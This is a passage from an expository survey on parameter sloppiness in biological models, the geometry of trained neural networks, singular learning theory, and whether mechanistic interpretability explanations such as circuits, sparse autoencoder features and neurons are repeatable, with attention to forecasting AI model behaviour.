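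This test took place entirely inside one model, with the imaginary measurements centred on the fitted values, so it shows how wide the predictions would be but not whether they would be right. Within that limit, it suggests that knowing the parts separately does little to narrow a prediction until that knowledge is nearly complete.

### Five experiments that would fix every parameter

Apgar, Witmer and colleagues (2010) argued in *Sloppy Models, Parameter Uncertainty, and the Role of Experimental Design* that the looseness came from the choice of experiments. They simulated 164,500 possible experiments on the same 48-parameter model. Each combined a dose of EGF, NGF or both with up to three proteins made 100 times more or less abundant. The best single experiment fixed 29 of the 48 parameter directions to within 10%. When they repeatedly added whichever experiment contributed the most new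 information, five experiments were enough to fix all 48 parameters to within 10%. Combining the individually most informative experiments did not achieve this even with twenty, and neither did choosing experiments at random.

Part of the reason is the reaction-speed formula Vx/(K + x), which the model uses for most of its reactions. When x is low, only the ratio V/K affects the data. Making a protein 100 times more abundant can raise x out of this range, so that V and K affect the data separately. Varying only the doses of growth factor fixed just 25 of the 48 parameters, and adding more experiments of this kind did not raise that number.

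Apgar and colleagues wanted to determine all the parameters because a drug's effect on the cell might depend on a combination of them that the existing data don't constrain. They warned that a prediction of such an effect "could be grossly incorrect".

In *Comment on “Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design”*, Chachra, Transtrum and Sethna (2011) replied that part of the improvement came from having much more data. The simulated experiments recorded every molecule at 100 time points. In his lecture *Optimal Experimental Design*, Transtrum (2017) said this was about 200 times as many measurements as in the original study. He added that the eigenvalues still spanned five orders of magnitude, but accepted the main conclusions. In their *Reply to Comment*, Hagen, Apgar and colleagues (2011) maintained that the parameters are "in principle knowable".

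The 2010 calculation used the true parameter values to choose the experiments, which no real experimenter could do. Hagen, White and Tidor (2013), in *Convergence in parameters and predictions using computational experimental design*, removed this advantage. They started with one ordinary experiment and used the current best fit to choose each new one. After six more, nearly all the parameters were within 10% of their true values, and none was off by more than 30%. Predictions improved too. Across all 150,475 candidate experiments, the largest error in each was typically around 10%, and for Erk it was almost always smaller. So when the equations are right, learning the parameters improves predictions under new conditions. The last few experiments improved predictions least, because few conditions depend strongly on the parameters those experiments determined.

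Sometimes one well-chosen observation can rule out most of a model's parameter space. *Simulating is not always understanding* (2026), which questions whether sloppiness is good news, gives the example of a minimal model constrained to be bistable, meaning that it can settle into either of two stable states. Only about 2% of the parameter space was consistent with bistability.

### Fitting an approximate model to a more detailed one

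In these successful simulations, the same equations generated the data and were fitted to them. White and colleagues asked what would happen if the equations left something out, as every real model's equations do. They built a more detailed model to stand in for reality instead of running the five experiments on cells.

The 48-parameter model treats each enzyme reaction as a single step. A more detailed model of the same network has 70 parameters. In it, the enzyme binds to its target, and the pair then either separates or yields the product. White's team fitted the 70-parameter model to simulated data from the original experiments, so that the two models agreed on those experiments. They also chose parameter values for which the one-step formula should be wrong by no more than 10% in any reaction. They then used the detailed model to simulate the five experiments that Apgar's team had selected,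 added noise, and fitted the 48-parameter model to the results.

The 48-parameter model could not fit the roughly 7,000 data points. With errors measured in units of the noise, a good fit would have had a sum of squared errors of about 7,000, but the sum never fell below 96,000, so the typical error was nearly four times the noise. Under the new experimental conditions, the detailed model had about 60 parameter combinations with visible effects, too many for a 48-parameter model to reproduce.

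White's team treated the misfit as additional uncertainty. This raised the parameter errors from 10% to just under 40%, still far below the initial uncertainty of up to a factor of a million. But it also raised the error on protein activity from 10% to about 40%, so that one standard deviation either side covered almost the whole possible range. Transtrum calls this outcome "parameters without predictions" in a lecture.

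The complete loss of predictive power depends partly on how they accounted for error. They used one multiplier for all the data and treated the misfit as random, although it was systematic and some time series fitted much worse than others. They acknowledged that this assumption doesn't hold here and that a better description of the error might make some of the predictions useful again.

Their other example used real measurements to fit a six-parameter model of how irradiated intestinal cells repair their DNA. Fitted to 19 experiments, the model reproduced the finding that survival depends on whether a large dose comes before or after a small one. The team then ran nine new experiments chosen to pin down the parameters, along with seven repeats. When they fitted the model to all 35 experiments, the estimated model error rose from 0.76 to 2.0 times the noise, and the model no longer predicted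 the effect of dose order.

They explain both results by the lack of a gap in a sloppy spectrum. The details a model omits have eigenvalues only a little smaller than the smallest one it includes, so an experiment that can detect the effects of the model's weakest parameters tends to detect the omitted details too. If each eigenvalue is r times the one before and λ is the smallest in the model, the omitted details add roughly λr/(1 − r) to the squared error. Better experiments increase λ, which constrains the parameters more tightly but also increases this error.

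Hagen's team had run into the same problem in 2013. They added one weak reaction to the model that generated the data and left it out of the model they fitted. The fit succeeded for the first experiment and two designed ones, then failed at the third. Hagen and colleagues saw this failure as useful because it shows that the equations need correcting. White's team wanted predictions from a model that will always be approximate, so they saw it as a reason to limit the experiments to conditions where the approximation holds. They also pointed to the alternative of choosing experiments that depend on the same few parameter combinations as the desired prediction.

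### Narrow error bands around wrong predictions

A model that predicts one variable accurately can still fail on others, and this is easier to miss than a failed fit. In *Predictive power of non-identifiable models*, Grabowski, Nałęcz-Jawecki and Lipniacki (2023) simulated a chain of four proteins governed by nine parameters and fitted the correct equations to the activity of the last protein alone. The parameters remained uncertain by about two orders of magnitude, yet the model accurately predicted how that protein would respond to two very different patterns of stimulation. It could not predict the other three proteins, and its error bands for them were very wide.

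They then fitted a simplified chain with only two proteins. It matched the original data with some discrepancy, but it predicted the response to a new pattern of stimulation inaccurately, even though its error bands were about as narrow as those of the correct model. A version with two extra feedback loops that the simulated system lacked predicted as well as the correct one. The width of the bands reflects how much freedom the data leave the model, and does not indicate whether the model is correct. Preston and colleagues therefore consider it vital to check predictions against data not used in the fit.

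### Where the comparison with neural networks stops

In the direct-measurement test, one poorly measured rate ruins the prediction only because its value is uncertain. Someone with access to a neural network's weights knows their exact values, so the test doesn't show how much that access helps in predicting an AI model's behaviour.

The studies are more relevant to an outsider who sees only a model's answers, and suggest that such a person may be able to forecast some behaviour without recovering the weights. They are also a caution for anyone who replaces the weights with a simplified explanation, because that explanation is an approximate model with parts left out. Researchers have to test networks directly to find out how complete a circuit explanation must be before it improves a forecast.

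## Measurements on trained networks: how many directions matter

Even a small image classifier has over a thousand times as many parameters as the cell models in the biology studies. Researchers have its weights, so they can compute its Fisher information matrix and check directly whether it is sloppy. They can also train many networks on the same task and measure how much their predictions differ. The predictions, which matter most to forecasters, are far more alike than the weights.

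### The spectrum of an image classifier

In *Optimization and variability can coexist*, Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) studied ResNet20, a network with about 270,000 weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, until it classified every training image correctly. The full Fisher matrix would have about 73 billion entries, so they estimated its eigenvalues from 1,500 images and checked that larger samples gave the same spectrum.

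The network has about ten stiff directions, the same as the number of classes, followed by a long tail of smaller eigenvalues with no obvious lower limit. The density of eigenvalues in the tail is proportional to 1/λ, so there are as many between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1. Sloppy models have the same even logarithmic spacing, but here it extends over many thousands of directions.

This pattern emerges during training, as moderate eigenvalues shrink and join the tail, so having many weights is not enough to produce it. When the researchers shuffled the labels, so that the network could only memorise them, it again reached a perfect score on the training images, but it had more moderate and large eigenvalues and fewer of the smallest ones. The architecture and the number of weights were the same both times, so the spectrum depends on the task as well as on the network.

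Bauer and colleagues found similar spectra in biology. In a 20-parameter model of three groups of nerve cells that drive a crab's feeding rhythm, the eigenvalues span a factor of about ten billion. They calculated that the parameters of a large population of sloppy systems can vary widely while the population's average performance stays arbitrarily close to the best possible. Two equally good networks may therefore have very different weights. But a sloppy direction usually mixes many components, and it doesn't make any single component dispensable. In the fly embryo, for example, readjusting all the other parameters cannot repair the damage from knocking out a gene.

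### Comparing 151,407 models by their predictions

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) made the largest comparison of trained networks' predictions, in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations. The architectures ranged from simple fully connected networks to convolutional networks and transformers, with 0.3 to 43.9 million parameters. The configurations also differed in the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights), its settings, the random starting weights, and whether training used regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. They saved each network at about 70 points during training, which gave 151,407 usable models.

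Models with different architectures can be compared by their predictions on the same images, even though their weights can't be compared number by number. For each image, the calculation starts with the product of the two models' probabilities for each class. The square roots of these products, added up over the ten classes, come to 1 if the models agree exactly and less if they don't. The distance between the models is the negative logarithm of this sum, averaged over all the images. In a two-class problem, if one model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5, the sum is √0.45 + √0.05, or 0.894, and the distance is 0.11.

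A model's predictions on the 50,000 training images form a point with 450,000 coordinates, nine per image, because the tenth probability follows from the other nine. To see how much of this space the models occupy, Mao and colleagues made a table of the distances between all pairs of models, subtracted the row and column averages, and computed the eigenvectors of the result. Each eigenvector gives every model one coordinate on a map, and the size of its eigenvalue indicates how much of the table that coordinate reproduces. Some eigenvalues are negative, and differences in their coordinates reduce the distance between two models.

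The first three coordinates account for 76% of the structure in the table and the first fifty for 98%. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, three coordinates account for about 84% and fifty for 96%.

The researchers also compared whole training runs, matching models at points where they had moved equally far from uniform guessing towards the correct labels. The runs grouped mainly by architecture, then by optimiser and batch size (the number of images per update). Regularisation, learning rate and starting weights made little difference. A large residual network followed almost the same path as a small one but got further along it with the same number of updates.

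The 76% figure is less surprising given what the coordinates mean. The first orders the models by their distance from the correct labels, which equals half the training loss. The sample contains dozens of snapshots of every run, so much of the variation comes from how far training has progressed. Mao and colleagues preserved the distances about as well with a map built from only four points: uniform guessing, the correct labels, and two averages of models, one from early in training and one from late. They suggest that all the networks learn the same easy images first and the same hard ones last.

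The 10,000 unseen test images are more informative for a forecaster than the training images. Predictions on them are also low-dimensional, with 63% of the structure in three coordinates and 95% in fifty, but the architectures differ more than they do on the training images. Fully connected networks had a median error of 1.5% on the training images and 39.7% on the test images, while the large residual network had 0.0% and 9.6%. Networks with the same architecture tended to fail on the same test images. A forecaster who knows a network's architecture therefore knows a good deal about its mistakes, and an outsider can often find out the architecture without inspecting any weights. A few images are also enough to place a model, since a map built from the distances between networks' predictions on 50 images preserved most of the original structure.

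The weights showed no such regularity. When Mao and colleagues analysed runs of one configuration from different random starts, the share of weight variation that a few dimensions could explain fell in proportion to the number of starts.

### Why the predictions stay in so few dimensions

A sum of two exponentials is sloppy because its curve is always smooth, but deep networks are flexible enough to fit random labels, so their possible predictions fill the whole space. In a follow-up paper, *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) attribute the low dimension to the data and the training process instead.

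Their argument uses linear models, where they can calculate the course of training exactly. In these models, the errors on the training data split into independent patterns, one for each eigenvector of the input correlation matrix. Each step of gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights to reduce the loss, multiplies the error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ by 1 − αλ, where α is the step size. With α = 0.5, a pattern with eigenvalue 1 loses half its error in one step, while a pattern with eigenvalue 0.001 takes about 1,400 steps. In samples of images, text and birdsong, the researchers found that these eigenvalues fall steeply and span many orders of magnitude. All training runs therefore make their early progress along the same few patterns and hardly move along the rest.

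According to this analysis, the number of dimensions depends on how fast the eigenvalues of the data fall, how large the initial weights are compared with the weights that solve the task, and the number of training steps. Small initial weights start all runs near the same predictions and keep the number of dimensions low. Large initial weights spread the runs out, and long training then lets them differ in many more directions.

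The proofs cover linear models and a related class called kernel machines. The link to deep networks is an observed resemblance. Linear models trained on CIFAR-10 trace out a similar surface, and one can place the deep networks quite accurately on a map built from the linear models alone. If the explanation carries over to deep networks, their predictions cluster because of the data they trained on, whereas a sloppy model from biology has equations that restrict its predictions under any conditions. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a network's predictions would cluster in the same place, or at all, if it had trained on different data.

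### Exactly flat directions and the learning coefficient

Some eigenvalues of a neural network's Fisher matrix are very small, and others are exactly zero because of symmetries such as the rescaling of ReLU neurons. The model y = abx is a simpler example. If the true slope is 6, the perfect fits form the curve ab = 6, and the Fisher matrix at any point on it has one zero eigenvalue, which corresponds to movement along the curve.

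If the true slope is 0, the fit is perfect wherever a = 0 or b = 0, which gives two lines crossing at the origin. With inputs of average square 1, the squared error is a²b², so it rises as a⁴ along the diagonal a = b. Both eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix are zero at the origin, even though changing both parameters together increases the error, because the matrix captures only quadratic increases.

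Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures volume instead. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose loss lies within ε of the minimum. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here λ is the learning coefficient (not an eigenvalue, as earlier), c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. If the data fix all d parameters, the region is an ellipsoid whose radii are proportional to √ε, and λ = d/2. Flat directions make λ smaller. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe λ as the number of additional bits needed to specify a parameter setting that is half as far from the best fit.

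Levine (2026) uses the loss a²b² as an example in *Math for AI safety*. On the square where a and b run from −1 to 1, the area with loss below ε is 4√ε(1 + ½ ln 1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For the bowl-shaped loss a² + b², the area is πε and λ = 1. At ε = 0.0001, the first area is 0.22 and the second is 0.0003, so a random point in the square is about 700 times as likely to have a loss this low under a²b² as under a² + b².

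The local learning coefficient is the same exponent computed only near the weights that training reached. No smooth, reversible change of coordinates alters it (*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, 2026), so it avoids the objection about units that critics raise against eigenvalues.

Bayesian learning averages over all parameter settings, weighting each by how plausible the data make it. Watanabe proved that, after n examples, its expected error on new data from the same source is about λ/n, where λ is the coefficient. If two solutions have equal loss, the odds in favour of the one with the lower coefficient grow roughly as n raised to the difference between their coefficients. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 1, that is a factor of about 10,000.

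Real networks learn by gradient descent, and Levine says it is an open question whether gradient descent chooses solutions in the same way. Wang and Murfet found some encouraging evidence in small transformers trained to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly: one checked that the brackets nested correctly, and the other checked only that there were as many closing as opening brackets. When they reweighted the training examples to raise the coefficient of one rule, the proportion of networks that learned each rule shifted as they had predicted. Levine also points out that even if gradient descent does favour low coefficients, the theory does not imply that the favoured solution is the one the developer intended.

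For a large network, researchers can only estimate the coefficient. They randomly sample weights near the trained values, favouring those with low loss, and measure the average rise in loss. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the estimate for transformers as nβ times this average rise, where β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The result depends on β and on how tightly the researcher keeps the weights near their trained values. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) warns that the usual sampling method has no theoretical guarantee of converging, and gives exact calculations for models with two parameters.

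Even when a low coefficient indicates many flat directions, the weights that produce a network's behaviour can fill only a tiny part of the space. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied Pythia 31M, a very small language model. They put the chance that random starting weights would already behave almost exactly like the trained model at one in 10 to the power of 360 million. Their method tends to underestimate this chance, but only an enormous error would change the conclusion.

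### Checking the measure against a known circuit

Changing the weights of an important component should raise the loss quickly. Ji, Wang and Sun tested this in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), using Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. The model has 144 components (attention heads and MLPs), and its makers released 154 snapshots from its training.

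The task was to close nested brackets in the right order. Ji and colleagues first identified a circuit of 26 components without using any geometry, by removing parts of the model's activations and checking how its answers changed. Removing the patterns that keep track of open brackets cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, whereas removing random patterns of the same size left it at around 60%. They then ranked all 144 components by estimated local learning coefficient and by the effect of switching each one off. In the final model, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean identical order.

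Over the course of training, changes in a component's total curvature (the sum of its Fisher eigenvalues) had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its effect. The correlation was still 0.50 when the researchers replaced each component's own effect with the median effect of all 144, so most of the agreement reflects a trend across the whole model. A more specific measure, how much the predictions respond to slightly scaling a component's output, had a correlation of 0.97 with the component's own effect. That high correlation is less impressive because scaling an output down is a mild version of switching it off.

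Redundancy caused a further problem, because the eight attention heads in the first layer can stand in for one another. Removing all eight does far more damage than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Changes in the heads' summed curvature correlated with changes in that sum (0.71), but hardly at all with changes in the effect of removing all eight together (0.03).

The study also found no fixed number of directions that matter in this model, because the spectrum has no gap. The count depends on how much curvature a direction needs to be included. Over part of the range, lowering that threshold by a factor of 100 raised the count about fifteenfold. Near the trained weights, nearly all of the estimated coefficient came from the Fisher matrix, and the higher-order terms typically added about 0.03%. Singular learning theory gave a better definition here but added little information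 beyond the curvature.

These results come from one model on an artificial task. On natural text containing brackets, where the researchers had not identified a circuit, the correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.16.

### Directions that are flat only on average

The Fisher matrix is an average over examples. If only one image in 50,000 depends on a direction, averaging divides that image's contribution by 50,000, and the direction looks sloppy however strong the dependence is. This matters for forecasting rare behaviour.

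Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found that a language model uses its flat directions. They estimated the loss curvature of the MLP layers in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model from about 20 million tokens of text, then deleted the flattest components of the weights. The model recited far less memorised text and got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but it could still reason logically and find facts in a passage it was given. Sums like 36+59 evidently depend on directions that hardly affect the average loss on ordinary text.

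Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) showed in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* that a direction's rank can also change with the dataset. They trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 after giving 10% of the images wrong labels, which the network had to memorise. Then they kept only the part of the weights that lay along the stiffest directions. When they computed those directions from correctly labelled images, the reduced network lost much of what it had memorised and gave some of the mislabelled images their true class. But when they included the mislabelled images in the calculation, the stiffest directions of the network as a whole mixed the real task with the memorised labels, so keeping only those directions no longer separated the two.

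The separation also depended on the layer. In another experiment, the researchers added 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels. In the first layer, about 45 directions were enough for nearly full accuracy on the photographs, but at that number the network got less than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together, and no choice of directions separated them.

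Most of these measurements come from image classifiers or from language models much smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and nearly all of them use inputs similar to the training data. A developer who wants to know whether a direction matters for an unusual kind of prompt has to include such prompts when computing the matrix.

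## Repeatability tests: does a network have one correct mechanistic explanation?

The Clock and the "bag of heuristics" are different explanations of how the same language models add. Better tools may show that one of them is wrong, or the tests that researchers apply to explanations may accept more than one. Language models are too large to check this directly, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough for a computer to list and test every candidate explanation. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes.

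### Two routes to an explanation

A mechanistic explanation consists of an algorithm and a statement of where in the network each step happens. Researchers usually start with one and then look for the other.

Researchers who start with the location look for a circuit, a small subnetwork that still gives the network's answers. They remove neurons and connections until only the circuit is left, then work out what each remaining neuron computes. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network disagree, so a circuit that matches the network on three inputs out of four has an error of 0.25. To interpret the circuit, the researcher translates each neuron's activation into a value such as true or false. The translation is consistent if applying the algorithm's next step to one layer's translated values always gives the next layer's translated values.

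Researchers who start with the algorithm write it down and then search the network for groups of neurons that behave like its variables. They test a match with an interchange intervention, a kind of activation patching that uses two inputs, a base and a source. They run the algorithm on the source and note the value of one variable, then run it on the base with that variable set to the noted value. They do the same in the network, copying the activations of the neurons that supposedly hold the variable from the source run into the base run. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs for which the algorithm and the network then give the same output. Four possible inputs make 16 pairs, so agreement on 12 gives an IIA of 0.75.

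### Thousands of explanations for one logic gate

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then followed both routes, though in this example they tried only two algorithms on the algorithm-first route.

| Route | What should be unique | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | The circuit | 85 circuits with zero error |
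| Circuit first | The interpretation of a circuit | 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, on average |
| Algorithm first | The algorithm | Both algorithms reach an IIA of 1 |
| Algorithm first | The location of an algorithm | 159 perfect matches between the two algorithms and parts of the network |

The circuit-first route alone gives 85 × 535.8, or about 45,543 explanations of a truth table with four rows.

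Another of their XOR networks shows how this happens. They list all 24 interpretations of one of its circuits. Both neurons in the circuit's first hidden layer are most active when neither input is on, less active when one is on, and least active when both are. A researcher can read either neuron as a test for "not both inputs" by setting a low cut-off for "true", or as a test for "neither input" by setting a high one. XOR is true when "not both" is true and "neither" is false, so the circuit needs one neuron for each test. Half of the 24 interpretations assign the tests to the neurons one way and half the other way, and all of them fit the recorded activations.

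An interchange intervention could separate these two readings. With (0,0) as the base and (0,1) as the source, the intervention copies the first neuron's activation from the source run into the base run. If the neuron tests for "not both", the output should stay at 0, because both inputs pass that test, but if it tests for "neither", the output should change to 1. Perfect IIA requires such predictions to hold for every pair of inputs, so it is stricter than consistency. Even so, four of 56 logical formulas for XOR met this standard in this network.

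The totals somewhat overstate the variety, because a circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a separate circuit, and the same algorithm in a different place in the network counts as a separate explanation. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest or sparsest candidate still left more than one explanation.

### Larger networks and more tasks

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 on the circuit-first route and from 8 to 3,700 on the algorithm-first route. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm match. The true circuit counts are higher because the search skipped the densest circuits.

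Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. This is the most hopeful result in the study for work on language models, because these models learn a vast number of tasks. However, the number of explanations did not clearly fall any further after four gates.

The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not list all of its circuits, but they could list those in its last few layers, which have only three neurons each, and found 3,209 that worked. Each of these forms a circuit for the whole network when joined to the untouched earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits. Nobody can run such a count on a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at that scale, but say that someone would have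 to demonstrate that it does.

### Circuits that depend on the example prompts

In a large model, a search algorithm returns one circuit and doesn't show how many others would have passed. Which circuit it returns depends on the examples used to define the behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites another 2025 study led by Méloux, which found that a standard search method returns markedly different circuits when the researcher paraphrases the prompts.

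Anani and colleagues devised a remedy that works with any search method. They delete each example with some probability p, run the search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep a neuron or connection if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and rule it out if it is absent from more than that share. They leave everything in between undecided and drop it from the circuit. They proved that these decisions stay the same, with 99.9% confidence, for any set of examples that differs from the original by at most r additions, deletions or replacements, where

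r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p, rounded down.

For image classifiers they used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. The formula gives 1.17 for these values, so the guarantee covers a change to one image. Larger sets of examples tolerate more deletion, and in some settings the guarantee covered 59 changes.

The resulting circuits are smaller than ordinary ones. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, they had 38% to 75% fewer connections on three text tasks and still produced the right answer on every prompt similar to those used to find them. In an image classifier's circuit for digital watches, many of the dropped neurons responded to hands and wrists, which often appear in pictures of watches. Circuits that Anani and colleagues found separately on two collections of pictures also overlapped more than ordinary circuits did, except on one collection where the results varied widely.

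The circuits' high accuracy on images is of limited use for forecasting the network's behaviour. On ImageNet photographs, the certified circuits named the right class 95% of the time, against 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network. On a set of deliberately difficult photographs, the circuits reached 94% and the full network 7%. A circuit scores so highly because the researchers tested it only on pictures of its own class, after removing neurons that favour other classes. The score therefore measures how often the circuit recognises its class, such as crocodiles, rather than how often it agrees with the network. If the circuit recognises crocodiles that the network misses, it fails to predict those mistakes.

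The guarantee also applies to only one search method at a time. Two methods can return different circuits that are each perfectly stable, so a certified result is repeatable but not necessarily the only valid one.

### Sparse autoencoders and their random seeds

Many researchers describe a network in terms of features that don't correspond to single neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. To find such features, they train a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations of the first. It turns a list of activations h into a much longer list of feature strengths z, and then tries to rebuild h from z:

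z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. In a common version, TopK, it keeps only the k largest entries. Training adjusts the weights W and constants b to make the rebuilt list ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping z sparse, so that only a few features are active on any token. Each feature has a direction, the pattern it adds to ĥ when active. A person or another AI model labels the feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

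An SAE starts from random weights, which are set by a "seed". If it finds the features that the language model actually uses, a different seed should lead it to the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their seed. They paired the features of two SAEs to make the paired directions as similar as possible overall. They did this once using the vectors that detect features and once using the vectors that rebuild the activations. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

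Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. Smaller SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a much smaller language model, shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different random seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training raised the overlap, but adding features lowered it, so SAEs become less repeatable as researchers enlarge them to get a more complete list of features.

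Some of the features unique to one seed are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatic test rated its label as accurate. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to single characters or small groups of characters inside longer words. A sensible label is therefore weak evidence that a feature is more than a product of one training run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful way to divide up a network's activity rather than a list of its true components. In their survey, Barez and colleagues similarly recommend presenting SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

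### Unstable features in subspaces that recur

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, and calculated how often each feature of one SAE had a close match in the others. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. About half of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

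This looks much better than the 30% for Llama 3 8B, but the model and the SAEs were smaller, and Paulo and Belrose had already found more overlap in such cases. Gerasimov and colleagues found unstable features in every model they tried. With more training, the unstable share in GPT-2 levelled off at around 8%. An older type of SAE brought it below 1% but rebuilt the activations less accurately.

Unstable features matter less to the model's predictions. The researchers switched off random groups of features and let GPT-2 continue from the rebuilt activations. Because unstable features are active less often, the researchers switched off four of them for every stable one. Switching off the stable features still damaged next-token prediction much more. The unstable features also tended to respond to word fragments, punctuation or capital letters, while stable ones more often responded to phrases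 and broader groups of meanings.

As with flat directions in the weights, the network may depend on an unstable feature for rare inputs even if the feature has little effect on the average loss. Such a feature is active on only about two tokens in a thousand.

The directions of the unstable features change individually from seed to seed, but together they occupy a similar subspace each time. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs find the same region of activation space and divide it up differently. In a plane, for example, any two directions that aren't parallel are enough to describe every point, so any such pair works equally well. In the dose example, the data likewise fixed the ratio V/K but not V and K individually.

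To check that this could produce the pattern, Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial data from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the features confined to one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs partly recovered the plane as a whole. They don't claim that every unstable feature in a language model arises this way.

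The recurring subspace in GPT-2 is also much less specific than a plane. By their measure, its effective dimension is about 60% of the whole activation space's, compared with 80% for the stable features. Knowing that something happens within such a large subspace does little to help a forecaster predict which prompts will trigger it.

Repeatability is still a valuable check. When the researchers trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, the stable features mostly disappeared, yet automatic tests still gave many of the feature labels high scores. They also built new SAEs from the features that recurred most often across seeds. After brief further training, these SAEs reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary SAEs. A researcher willing to train several SAEs can therefore get a repeatable list of features by leaving out those that vary between runs.

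Barez and colleagues explain that this kind of method recovers a unique set of features if the features' directions are close to perpendicular, which is probably not the case in language models. They describe recent work that retrains the language model together with the SAE to force the directions apart. This makes the features identifiable, but they belong to the retrained model.

### Single neurons as the unit of explanation

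Neurons avoid the seed problem because they are part of the network itself, so two researchers who look up the same neuron will find the same weights and activations. Researchers had largely given up on neurons because so many seemed to have several unrelated functions, but several studies in 2026 challenged that view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computation as SAE features do.

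In October, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata suggests that many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things began with one idea and expanded from it during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as "one thing".

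The essay drew both praise and criticism. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

More systematic evidence followed in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay. The researchers had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers accept that some neurons do have several unrelated roles.

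Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector to the model's running total, scaled by its activation. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both in a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in an unrelated one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a single fact usually depends on many neurons, most of which represent something related to it.

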